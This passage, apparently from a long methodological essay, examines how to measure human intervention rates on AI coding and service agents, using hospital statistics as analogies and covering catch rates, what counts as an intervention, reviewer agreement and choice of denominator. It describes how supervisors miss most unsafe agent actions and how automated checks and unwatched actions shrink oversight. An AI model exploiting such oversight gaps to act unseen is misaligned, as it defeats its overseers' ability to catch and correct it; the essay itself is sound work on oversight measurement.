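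*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study. Twelve of them, or 5.3 percent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 94.1 percent of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of uninfected people. The correction lowered the estimated share with HIV to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

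The same difficulty is worse with agents, because human supervisors may catch a far smaller share of errors than an HIV test catches of infections. The next table combines the 3 percent refusal rate from real use with the 13.6 percent catch rate from the paid testers, at three possible false-alarm rates.

| Assumed false-alarm rate (f) | Implied share of unsafe actions (p) | Implied escaped errors per 10,000 prompts |
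|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | about 1,900 |
| 2.5% | 4.5% | about 390 |
| 2.9% | 0.9% | about 80 |

This calculation mixes a refusal rate from ordinary users with a catch rate from paid testers. The table only illustrates how sensitive the answer is to f, and none of its results estimates how often Claude Code proposes something unsafe. Raising f from 2.5 to 2.9 percent, a change few operators could detect, cuts the implied share of unsafe actions by almost four-fifths.

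The formula is so sensitive because it divides by s − f, which is about 0.11 when s is 13.6 percent and f is 2.5 percent. Any error in the measured refusal rate therefore becomes nine times as large in the result. The result also depends heavily on the catch rate. If f is 2.5 percent, the testers' early catch rate of 17 percent implies that 3.4 percent of actions are unsafe, while their late catch rate of 5 percent implies 20 percent.

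The formula fails if s and f are equal, because the denominator is zero. Supervisors would then be as likely to stop a safe action as an unsafe one, so their interventions would carry no information about the agent. A false-alarm rate above 3 percent would make the result in this example negative, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative result can occur when s and f come from conditions that do not match the main study. With an agent, this might happen if someone tests supervisors on a quiet morning and applies those rates to a whole year of work.

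Comparing two deployments requires a separate catch rate (s) and false-alarm rate (f) for each. If an analyst corrected B's intervention rate using the s and f of invented deployment A, B's agent would appear to take unsafe actions 1 percent of the time, when the true figure is 4 percent. The correction would assume that B's supervisors are as attentive as A's, which is what the analyst needed to find out.

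An operator can avoid estimating f by having someone check each intervention afterwards. If a share v of the interventions stopped something unsafe, then rv equals ps, and p is rv divided by s. Suppose that a third of Claude Code users' refusals were justified on safety grounds, a figure invented for this example. The share of unsafe actions would then be 1 percent divided by the testers' catch rate of 13.6 percent, or about 7 percent. Waymo's engineers did the first step, checking the interventions, by replaying takeovers in a simulator to find the ones that mattered.

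The operator would still need the catch rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that the supervisor catches. It cannot be calculated from interventions alone, because they don't include the errors the supervisor missed. The operator would have to measure it by planting errors in the same deployment or by auditing actions that nobody interrupted.

### Whether a high rate can be a good sign

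If better supervision raises the catch rate, it should also raise the intervention rate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in a test of approval screens, while the agent's behaviour stays the same. Eighty volunteers each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless unless the reviewer knew about earlier steps. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file it had built from data the user wanted kept private.

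The researchers assigned each volunteer to one of four screens. The simplest gave a short description of the agent's next action, and the second added the action's exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth arranged the same facts as the third to show the action's consequences.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests refused (s) | Safe requests refused (f) | All requests refused (r) |
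|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 40.0% |
| Arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 45.0% |

At each step the intervention rate rose and fewer unsafe requests got through. With the fullest screen, volunteers' refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 percentage points and their refusals of safe ones by 6. Greater suspicion alone cannot account for this. If these volunteers had refused extra requests at random, refusals of safe requests would have risen more than refusals of unsafe ones, because there were more approvals of safe requests to begin with.

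The study was small, with 20 unpaid volunteers per screen, and the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in any normal deployment. If only 1 percent were unsafe and the volunteers behaved the same way, 95 percent of the refusals on the fullest screen would be false alarms. A deployment could therefore have a high intervention rate either because its supervisors were well informed or because they were merely nervous.

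There is more evidence from hospitals on whether high counts can come from good work. After major surgery, patients can develop dangerous blood clots in their veins or lungs, and American quality programmes compare hospitals by how many clots they record. But doctors usually need a scan to find a clot, so a hospital that scans more patients finds more. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined records of 954,926 discharges after surgery from 2,786 hospitals. Per 1,000 discharges, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least performed 32 scans and recorded 5.0 clots, while the quarter that scanned most performed 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots, after adjustment for differences between patients.

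A higher rate of clots among patients probably doesn't fully explain why doctors in the second group scanned more. Dividing clots by scans gives roughly 16 clots per 100 scans in the first group and 8 in the second. If doctors had only been responding to more patients with clots, each scan should have been about as likely to find one as in the first group. The lower yield suggests that they were also scanning patients whom other hospitals would not have scanned.

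Bilimoria and colleagues also found that hospitals with better scores for features such as accreditation gave preventive treatment slightly more often but had higher clot rates, at 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8 in the lowest-scoring hospitals. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) followed up with more detailed clinical data in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, and again found that scanning was the dominant influence on recorded clots. They suggested that a high rate might even be a sign of vigilant care. American programmes still use such figures. *The role of early venous duplex screening* describes a federal clot indicator as one of several measures designed to rank surgical programmes and penalise hospitals financially.

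Like a clot count, the number of interventions depends on how closely people look, but an intervention is also an attempt to prevent harm, so calls to a hospital's medical emergency team are a closer comparison. Ward staff call the team when a patient's vital signs deteriorate, hoping to treat the patient before the heart stops. When a hospital in Pittsburgh introduced objective criteria for making these calls, they rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 admissions, and cardiac arrests fell by 17 percent.

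*Effect of introduction of a rapid response system* covers a much longer period at a children's hospital, where the death rate had been steady for 15 years before the hospital set up an emergency team. The rate fell by 40 percent within a year and was about a third of its original level after 20 years. After the team was set up, the death rate tended to be lower when the rate of calls to the team was higher, but calls explained only 22 percent of the variation in deaths. Children's medicine also improved in many other ways over those two decades, so the team probably accounts for only part of the decline.

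Stronger evidence comes from the MERIT trial, which randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce an emergency team or continue as before. Hospitals with the new teams made more emergency calls but did not have significantly fewer cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions combined. Supporters of the teams point out that staff made fewer than 9 calls per 1,000 admissions, far below the rate in Pittsburgh, and argue that this was too few to make a difference. That is plausible, but it leaves the case for a high call rate resting mainly on before-and-after comparisons within hospitals.

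Hospital incident reports suggest that a high intervention rate is not always a good sign either. Staff in English hospitals report errors and near misses to a national database, and regulators have used the reporting rates to judge hospitals. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) expected safer hospitals to report more. But they found no relationship between reporting rates for 2011 and either death rates adjusted for patients' condition or patients' ratings of their care.

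The reporting rate was somewhat higher in hospitals where staff said the hospital encouraged reporting, and somewhat lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents. These relationships were weak, but they suggest that the count depended partly on whether people felt free to speak up. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety. They cited an earlier review of patients' case notes, which found that the national system picked up only about 5 percent of the errors that harmed patients. If a hospital's staff went from reporting 5 percent of harmful errors to reporting 10 percent, its count of them would double without any change in how it treated patients.

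## Decide which human acts count

The same work can produce an intervention count of 6 or 125, depending on which events are included. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a group of agents that translated six programs from C to safe Rust. The agents raised 125 problems they could not settle themselves. Another agent, which stood in for the user, resolved 96 of them, and the researchers counted the 29 that reached a person as interventions. The person corrected an agent that had gone off track in only six of those and clarified the task in ten. The 29 include three restarts after timeouts and similar faults, but not four other small repairs, such as restarting a hung agent.

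All of these choices are defensible, but operators who choose differently cannot compare their totals. California had this problem when car companies applied the same definition of a reportable disengagement differently.

### Ruling on nine kinds of event

The table applies the definition of an intervention to the events that operators are most likely to find in their logs.

| Event | Count it? | Effect on the count | What it shows about safety |
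|---|---|---|---|
| Refused permission | Yes | Small | The action did not happen, though the user may simply not have wanted it |
| Rejected plan | Yes, on its own line | Large | Often a disagreement about approach, before the agent has acted |
| Interruption | Yes, with its reason | Moderate | Sometimes a rescue, often impatience or a change of mind |
| Edit or correction | Yes, if it undoes or replaces the agent's work | Very large | Mostly the quality of the work |
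| Takeover | Yes, if the agent was still working | Usually small | The person did not want the agent to continue |
| Later reversal | Yes, dated to the original action | Grows as time passes | If the action was unsafe, supervisors missed it at the time |
| Question from the agent | No | Would be large on complex tasks | The agent asked before going on, rightly or wrongly |
| Handoff to staff | No, unless staff step in uninvited | Would be very large in customer service | Where the agent's ability or permission ends |
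| Block by an automated check | No | Would depend on the check's settings | The check judged an action risky, and no person acted |

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns. In another 45.7 percent, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Counting both kinds of response gives a rate of 50.2 percent, about eleven times the rate for interruptions alone. Edits are the hardest acts to classify, because people and agents often work on the same files.

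Much of that pushback is weak evidence about safety. The researchers counted it as a correction when users changed their minds, for example by telling the agent to skip the tests after all. The 45.7 percent is also a rough figure, because an AI model did the labelling. On 100 test messages, the model agreed with human reviewers 79 times about whether the user was pushing back.

Users also reject work without saying so. Only 59 percent of the code agents wrote in these sessions ended up in what users saved to their projects, and users discarded most of the rest. Some were fixing a mistake, while others may only have wanted to see what a solution would look like. A reviewer should count an edit if it undoes or replaces work the agent had presented as done, but not if it builds on that work, which is ordinary collaboration.

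A takeover should count as an intervention only if the agent has not finished the work, as when a programmer stops it halfway through a repair and completes the repair by hand. Publishing code that the agent has completed should not count.

Reversals can come weeks after an agent's action, so a deployment that has run for a year has had more time to accumulate them than one that started last month. Operators can account for this by counting only reversals made within a fixed period after the action, such as 30 days. They also need to keep the logs of work that users throw away. SWE-chat omits some of these logs because it includes a session only if the user saves some of its results.

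### Why people interrupt, and why the agent stops itself

People interrupt agents for many reasons, so an interruption may not be a sign of trouble. Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, along with 500,000 turns that the agent had ended itself, and published the most common reasons in February 2026.

| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
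| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| They changed their requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The published list of reasons for interrupting does not include the agent being about to do something dangerous. Such cases could be among the corrections, the complaints that the agent was excessive, or the 32 percent of interruptions that the list does not cover. At least 19 percent of all interruptions came from people who had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements, and none of these reasons suggests a fault in the agent.

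The rate can change a great deal depending on which reasons for interrupting are counted. Experienced users interrupted in about 9 percent of turns. If their reasons followed the overall pattern, an operator who counted only interruptions that supplied missing context or corrections would report about 3 percent. Claude's labels for these reasons are uncertain, because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the conversations by hand.

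On complex work, Claude Code asks people for help more often than they interrupt it. For the most complex goals in Anthropic's data, it asked questions in 16.4 percent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 percent, according to the software vendor Cosmic. Counting the questions as interventions would more than triple the intervention rate, if few turns had both. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while the agent asks questions roughly twice as often.

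Counting an agent's questions as interventions would penalise it for checking before it acted. Leaving them out would make an agent that asks about everything appear to need no supervision. Reporting a separate question rate avoids both problems, although a high rate is not always good. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. If the agent asks whether to delete a folder and the user says no, the reviewer should record a refused permission, because the user has rejected a specific action.

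In Baumann and colleagues' sessions, by contrast, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. They called the gap from Anthropic's results surprising. Part of it arises because Anthropic's 16.4 percent covers only the most complex goals. The two teams may also have defined a question differently. As an example of a question, Baumann and colleagues give a call to the agent's dedicated tool for asking users to choose between options. Counting only those calls would miss questions the agent typed at the end of an ordinary reply.

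### Rejected plans and refused permissions

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. In Plan Mode, the agent describes everything it intends to do, and the user can edit or approve the plan before work starts.

A combined rate therefore depends on how many plans a team reviews. Suppose two teams use the same agent and reject plans and permission requests at these rates. The first team reviews 1,000 permission requests and no plans. It refuses 30 requests, so its combined rate is 3 percent. The second reviews 800 permission requests and 200 plans, and it refuses 24 requests and rejects 78 plans. Its combined rate is 10.2 percent, more than three times as high.

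The second team could well be safer, because its users can catch a bad idea before the agent changes anything. Anthropic says overall strategy tends to be where users most want to exercise judgement. But rejecting a plan over the style of a web page prevents no harm, so plan rejections belong on their own line, with the reason for each.

Some logs may also record a rejected plan as an interruption. In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan was the agent's last step in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted, though it made up only 0.1 percent of all the agent's tool calls. An operator who added plan rejections to interruptions could count the same act twice. A reviewer can prevent this by counting a person's whole response to one proposal, including a refusal and the comment that explains it, as one intervention.

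### When an automated check replaces the human

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Previously, Claude Code asked the user for approval by default. In auto mode, an automated check reviews risky actions. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. A person has to step in only if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

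In an invented example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions that need approval, and users refuse 300. The operator then switches to auto mode, and the agent proposes the same 10,000 actions. Auto mode's check blocks 200, never three in a row or 20 in one session. Human refusals fall from 300 to zero, although the agent has not changed.

After the switch, users who had already chosen a default could keep it, and auto mode was optional at first for companies on the Enterprise plan. Two companies could therefore use the same agent for the same work and report very different human refusal rates because one had a Team plan and the other an Enterprise plan.

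Many users had already turned off some of the prompts that let them refuse an action. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Switching those sessions to auto mode would hardly have changed the number of human refusals.

OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex. According to its documentation, the new option, Auto-review, has a second agent answer requests that would otherwise go to a person, without changing the limits on what Codex may do. On OpenAI's internal traffic, the second agent approved 99.1 percent of these requests.

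Adding automated blocks to human refusals would not restore the old measure. The experiment with paid testers showed that the automated check and the people it replaced have different catch rates, so the total would also change even if the agent stayed the same.

Operators should report human interventions and automated blocks separately for each permission mode. For the automated check, they should report how many actions it reviewed, how many it blocked, how many blocks a person later overrode, and how many times it handed the decision back to a person. The payroll company Gusto reported through Anthropic that about 10 percent of its sessions since mid-May 2026 included a block. A count of human refusals would miss nearly all of those blocks.

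Much of this information is already in the logs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code records whether each permission decision was accepted or rejected, along with its source, such as a settings file or the user. The log vendor Elastic also lists an event for each change of permission mode. An operator should check how its version of Claude Code labels actions blocked by the auto-mode check before relying on these fields.

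Severity is a better measure of the change than either count. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained an action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were working on. Still, it gives no sign that fewer human refusals meant more serious harm.

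### Handoffs in customer service

In customer service, companies most readily publish the share of conversations that an agent passes to a human employee. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) puts this share at 32 percent for businesses that use the company's agents. Salesforce reports that the share held steady while the number of chats agents handled grew 170-fold over five quarters, and presents this as evidence that customers trust agents.

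When an agent hands a case to an employee, the handoff is usually not an intervention, because the employee has not refused or corrected anything. For example, a bank might tell its agent to pass on every report of a stolen card, so the agent would be following instructions each time it did. If the bank dropped that instruction, its handoff rate would fall and its customers would be worse off. An employee does intervene by stepping into a live chat to stop a wrong refund, or by cancelling the refund after a handoff.

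Salesforce doesn't say how many handoffs began with a customer's request, how many with a rule and how many with an employee intervening. It says that agents solved 7 out of 10 chats without human help, which is almost exactly the share they did not hand off. This suggests that Salesforce counts a chat as solved if it never reached a person. If so, a chat would count as solved even if the customer gave up.

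The sample probably also makes the agents look better than they are, because it includes only businesses that used agents every month from February 2025 to April 2026. A business that tried an agent and dropped it after bad results would not appear.

### A coding rule for two reviewers

Two people who read the same log independently should record the same interventions. They can do this by answering four questions about each event.

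| Question | Possible answers | Evidence to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | User or supervisor; other staff; the agent; an automated check | The source of the decision in the log |
| At what stage? | Plan; before the action; during it; after it | The order of events in the log |
| Why? | Unsafe or unauthorised; wrong but harmless; slow or stuck; the person's wishes changed; the person had enough help; unclear | The message, action or state that prompted the act |
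| How severe would the result have been? | No harm; easily reversible; serious; irreversible and widespread; unclear | What the action would have changed if nobody had stepped in |

An act counts toward the intervention rate only if a person uses it to refuse, correct, stop, take over or reverse something. The software in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* sets the same "human intervened" marker whether a reviewer overrides, edits or merely confirms a decision, so a rate based on that marker would wrongly include confirmations.

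The stage at which a human intervenes matters because an intervention during or after an action may come too late. Reviewers also need evidence of why the human intervened, or they will guess. *FLUID* (2026), a study of instructors who guide people through hands-on tasks, is a good model because its annotators link each intervention to the remark, action or state that triggered it, such as an error or a question.

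Severity is the hardest to judge, because an intervention prevents reviewers from seeing what would have happened without it. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) avoids this problem by using recordings in which the agent carried on, so the outcome is available to the annotator (an AI model following human guidelines). The annotator assesses what concrete loss an intervention would have prevented, and whether the agent had already noticed the problem and begun to recover. Reviewers of real interventions can assess the same things, but they must infer the answers or rerun the task in a test environment, much as Waymo replayed takeovers in a simulator.

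Fixed examples help reviewers apply the severity levels consistently. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

Two invented cases show how the rule works. In the first, a user refuses to let the agent run a test because she would rather run it herself. The reviewers record that a user intervened before the action because her wishes had changed, and that no harm was prevented. In the second, a user stops the agent while it is deleting customer records that he had asked it only to count. The reviewers record that a user intervened during the action because it was unauthorised, and that the result was serious. Both interventions add one to the total, but a buyer can learn about safety only from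 the second.

### Measuring whether the reviewers agree

Both reviewers should code the same sample without seeing each other's answers. The share of events on which they agree is easy to calculate but can mislead, because people who give the same common answer most of the time will often agree by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *a* is the share of events on which two reviewers agree and *c* is the share on which chance alone would make them agree, then:

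$$\kappa = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) had three people read a record of 56 actions by a coding agent and mark where someone should have intervened. One marked eight actions and another marked six, with three in common. These two therefore agreed on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86 percent. But since both left most actions unmarked, chance alone would have produced 78 percent agreement. Their kappa is only 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

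The other two pairs scored lower, at 0.09 and −0.18, and the three people never all marked the same action. Modgil also calculated *Krippendorff's alpha*, which works for more than two reviewers, and got 0.05. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from chance.

Baumann and colleagues reached much better agreement than Modgil's readers, on a different task. Two people sorted 90 user messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and everything else, with a kappa of 0.83. They had first refined their instructions together on ten other messages. Their task was also easier, because they classified something a user had visibly done, whereas Modgil's readers judged whether someone should have acted. Modgil's exact values mean little because they come from a single record, but the contrast suggests that reviewers will agree more readily on who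 acted and when than on how much harm an intervention prevented.

Severity may need a coarse scale for the same reason. Baumann and colleagues' reviewers scored the success of whole sessions from 0 to 100. They ranked the sessions similarly (a rank correlation of 0.76), but their agreement on the scores themselves was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Krippendorff's alpha can take the order of severity levels into account, so that confusing "serious" with "irreversible" counts as a smaller disagreement than confusing "serious" with "no harm".

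The operators should publish the raw counts and the level of agreement for each of the four questions. They should also add extra severe-looking events to the sample, because a random hundred may contain only one or two. To compare two deployments, the same reviewers should code a mixed sample from both, with the company names removed. If each company's staff coded only their own events, a stricter reviewer at one company could make its agent look more dangerous. If agreement on severity is still low, the operators can compare who acted and at what stage, but they can't reliably compare how much serious harm their supervisors prevented.

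## Choose what to divide by

In 1863 Florence Nightingale published a table that gave 24 London hospitals a mortality rate of 90.84 percent. William Farr, a physician who compiled England's official statistics on deaths, had divided the number of patients who died during 1861 by the number in the hospitals on one day, 8 April. Dividing by all the patients treated in a year gave 9.7 percent for the general wards of 14 London hospitals. John Bristowe, a London physician, showed that Farr's method would also give hospitals recovery rates of about 900 percent. *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings* (Iezzoni, 1996) describes the dispute that followed in the London medical press.

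Farr replied that death rates per patient ignored how long patients stayed. The average stay was 39 days at St Thomas's in London and 27 days at two Dublin hospitals. If patients in both cities died at the same rate per day, the share who died would still be about 44 percent higher at St Thomas's, because they stayed longer.

*Continuing controversies over "risks and rates"* (Vandenbroucke, 2003) defends Farr's figure as a count of deaths per 100 patient-years. A bed that is full all year provides one patient-year, however many people use it. With stays of about a month, a dozen patients pass through each bed in a year and several may die, so the rate can exceed 100 percent. Ninety deaths per 100 patient-years is the same as 1.73 per 100 patient-weeks, which would have alarmed far fewer people.

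The critics were right that most readers would mistake 90.84 percent for a patient's chance of dying. Bristowe also pointed out that length of stay affected Farr's rates. Suppose two hospitals each lose 10 percent of their patients, but one keeps them for 20 days and the other for 40. The first treats twice as many patients in each bed, so its death rate per bed is twice as high, even though its patients are no more likely to die.

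Farr measured how fast deaths occurred among people in hospital, while his critics wanted to know how likely a patient was to die before leaving. Anyone calculating an intervention rate for an AI agent faces a similar choice, with more possible units to divide by.

### What each denominator measures

| Divide by | Question the rate answers | What can change the rate even if the agent is no safer |
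|---|---|---|
| Sessions | How often do people intervene in one sitting? | Users start new sessions more often |
| Tasks | How often does a piece of work need a person to step in? | Users assign smaller tasks |
| Turns | How often do people intervene after giving an instruction? | Users ask for less in each instruction |
| Actions | How often do people intervene per step? | The agent takes more harmless steps |
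| Hours | How much intervening does an hour of work involve? | The agent runs more slowly |
| Risky actions | How often do people intervene when the agent could do serious harm? | Reviewers call more actions risky |

Sessions are easy to count in a product like Claude Code, but they vary widely in size. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. Anthropic cannot reliably group requests into sessions for agents that customers build on its models, so only those customers could calculate interventions per session.

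The number of actions per turn also varies. In a typical session, each prompt led to about five actions when the person seemed to be a novice at the task, and 12 when they seemed to be an expert. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often per turn than new users, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, but they might interrupt less often per action. If new users' turns contained five actions and experienced users' turns contained 12, new users would interrupt 10 times per 1,000 actions and experienced users 7.5 times. This calculation is only an illustration, because Anthropic rated people's expertise in the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

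Dividing by actions removes these differences in size, but it counts reading a file the same as deleting a database. An operator could halve its intervention rate by switching to an agent that takes twice as many steps to do the same work, if the extra steps were all harmless file reads.

Dividing interventions by hours is useful for planning staff time but poor for comparing agents that work at different speeds. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If users intervened at the same points in the same work, the hourly rate could be up to 2.5 times as high in fast mode, which would make the faster agent look worse.

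An operator also has to specify whether it is counting the agent's hours or the person's. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates human working time by adding up the 10-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. If an agent works for 40 minutes on one typed instruction, that adds 40 minutes to the agent's running time but only 10 to the person's working time. The intervention rate per human hour could therefore be four times the rate per agent hour.

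Dividing by the number of risky actions gives the closest measure of what a buyer worried about safety wants to know, but those actions are rare. If irreversible actions made up 0.8 percent of the total, as in Anthropic's sample of customer traffic, an operator would find only about 80 in every 10,000 actions. Both deployments would also need to use the same rule for what counts as risky and count only the interventions in those actions.

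### Two invented deployments that change places

The choice of denominator can decide which of two deployments has the higher rate. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Deployment C | Deployment D |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 200 | 1,000 |
| Actions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours the agent ran | 100 | 500 |
| Interventions | 40 | 100 |
| Interventions per session | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Interventions per hour | 0.4 | 0.2 |
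| Interventions per action | 0.4% | 1.0% |

People intervene twice as often in deployment C as in deployment D per session and per hour, but less than half as often per action. Sessions in both deployments last half an hour on average. C's agent takes 50 actions in that time and D's takes 10, so people have five times as many actions to object to in each C session.

C's vendor could truthfully advertise its rate per action, and D's vendor its rate per session. A buyer could make the comparison consistent by insisting on one denominator, but it could still mislead because none of these rates accounts for how much of the agents' work anyone saw.

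### Count only what someone could have stopped

*Watched exposure* is the part of the agent's activity during which a human could see an action and stop or correct it. Suppose C's users watch only 2,000 of their agent's 10,000 actions, while D's users watch all 10,000. If every intervention happened during watched actions, C's rate is 40 out of 2,000, or 2.0 percent, and D's is still 1.0 percent, so C now has the higher rate per action as well.

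Epidemiologists also leave out time in which the event they are counting could not happen. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2012), in *Incidence rates in dynamic populations*, use the example of a study that tests whether phoning causes car accidents. The investigator compares the accident rate while people are driving and phoning with the rate while they are driving without phoning. Hours when the car is parked belong in neither denominator. Similarly, nobody has a chance to interrupt an action that an agent takes while its user is asleep.

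The two rates per action are connected by the share of actions that people watched:

$$\frac{\text{interventions}}{\text{all actions}} = \frac{\text{interventions}}{\text{watched actions}} \times \frac{\text{watched actions}}{\text{all actions}}$$

For C, that is 2.0 percent times 20 percent, or 0.4 percent. C's low rate per action came entirely from the second factor.

The numerator has to count only interventions on actions that are in the denominator. If a C user finds a bad file the next morning and undoes the change, that is an intervention, but nobody was watching when the agent acted. The reversal belongs in a separate count of later reversals, divided by all the actions that someone eventually reviewed.

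Applying C's 2.0 percent to its 8,000 unwatched actions gives an estimate of 160 missing interventions, but this assumes people chose at random what to watch. The true number is probably lower if they stay for the database work and leave during routine edits, and could be higher if they leave during long and complicated jobs.

Some evidence suggests that people watch complicated jobs less. When Anthropic used Claude to assess individual tool calls by its customers' agents, a human appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, 67 percent on highly complex ones, and 73 percent overall. These numbers overstate human involvement in one respect, because Claude sometimes saw a human in the loop where there was none, but Anthropic also could not see any review that took place later in a customer's own systems. A person can also be involved in a task, for instance by writing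 the instructions, without being able to stop a particular action.

An operator can measure watched exposure more directly. Each permission prompt that waits for an answer is a watched action in the sense that someone could refuse it. Actions that run without a prompt are harder to classify. The operator could count one as watched if it appeared on an open screen, a person was active in the session, and there was enough time to interrupt it before it finished. Activity might mean a message or key press in the last few minutes, similar to METR's windows. Any such rule will misclassify some actions, but two operators who apply the same rule will make the same kinds of errors.

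Watched exposure measures people's opportunities to intervene, which they can miss, as Anthropic's paid testers did. Counting only watched actions excludes cases where nobody could have intervened, but an operator still needs the catch rate for the watched actions.

### Infections per catheter-day

Hospitals faced a similar problem with infections from *central lines*, tubes placed in a large vein. Only patients with a central line can get an infection from one, so the CDC, the US public-health agency, divides infections by *central line days*, the number of days patients had a line in place, and multiplies by 1,000. It separately calculates a utilisation ratio, central line days divided by all patient-days. The infection rate and the utilisation ratio correspond to the two factors in the equation above, with line days in place of watched actions.

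According to Vandenbroucke, the agency divided hospital infections by admissions until the early 1980s, which he compares to dividing a country's deaths by its births. By the early 1990s it had moved to rates per unit of patient time, as Farr had recommended.

The choice of denominator can change a rate greatly. *Epidemiology, microbiological characteristics, and antimicrobial resistance of device-associated healthcare-associated infections* reports 24 central-line infections in a neonatal intensive care unit between 2020 and 2025. That is 1.41 per 1,000 central line days but 0.12 per 1,000 patient-days, because babies had a central line on fewer than 9 percent of their days in the unit. A unit that used lines three times as often, with the same infection rate per line day, would have three times as many infections per patient-day.

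Device-days and watched exposure share a weakness as denominators. Patel, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, point out that when a hospital removes catheters from low-risk patients, the remaining catheters are in high-risk patients. Infections per catheter-day can then rise even though fewer patients become infected. They suggest that patient-days may be a better denominator where catheter use has fallen a lot.

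Something similar happens when users stop an agent from asking about harmless commands. In an invented example, a user sees 1,000 prompts and refuses 30 of them, or 3 percent. The user refuses nine of the 900 prompts for harmless commands and 21 of the 100 prompts for risky ones. The user then writes rules that let the harmless commands run without a prompt. If the agent and the user otherwise behave as before, the refusal rate rises to 21 percent.

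This could also explain C's higher rate per watched action. Suppose the 2,000 actions that C's users watched were exactly its risky ones. D's agent also took 2,000 risky actions, and 90 of D's 100 interventions were in those. The rate for risky actions is then 2.0 percent in C and 4.5 percent in D, so D's is higher again. Dividing by watched actions makes the comparison fairer, but it still needs an adjustment for how risky the work was.

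Removing an unnecessary central line removes the danger of infection from it, so a hospital deserves credit for using fewer. *Strategies to prevent central line-associated bloodstream infections in acute-care hospitals* recommends considering a measure that gives this credit by dividing a hospital's infections by the number predicted from its expected line use, instead of its actual line use. When an operator stops watching its agent, the agent can still do harm but the operator can no longer intervene, so crediting operators for watching their agents less would reward neglect.

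Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to use several measures together. They urge caution in comparing hospitals by catheter infection rates, because nobody has shown that the CDC's definition is valid for that purpose. Operators should likewise publish separate counts of interventions, watched actions, risky actions and all actions. A buyer can then calculate several rates and see whether the ranking of deployments changes with the denominator.

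### What else the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 depends on

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, a fall of 39 percent. This does not show whether staff objected to a smaller share of what they saw, because Anthropic's post does not give the length of the sessions, the number of actions in them or the share of those actions that staff watched.

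The table shows how much they matter. Only the 5.4 and 3.3 are real figures. In every row, the invented August session has 100 actions, and staff watched 80 of them, so 5.4 interventions works out to 6.8 per 100 watched actions.

| What changed by December | Actions per session | Share watched | Interventions per 100 watched actions |
|---|---|---|---|
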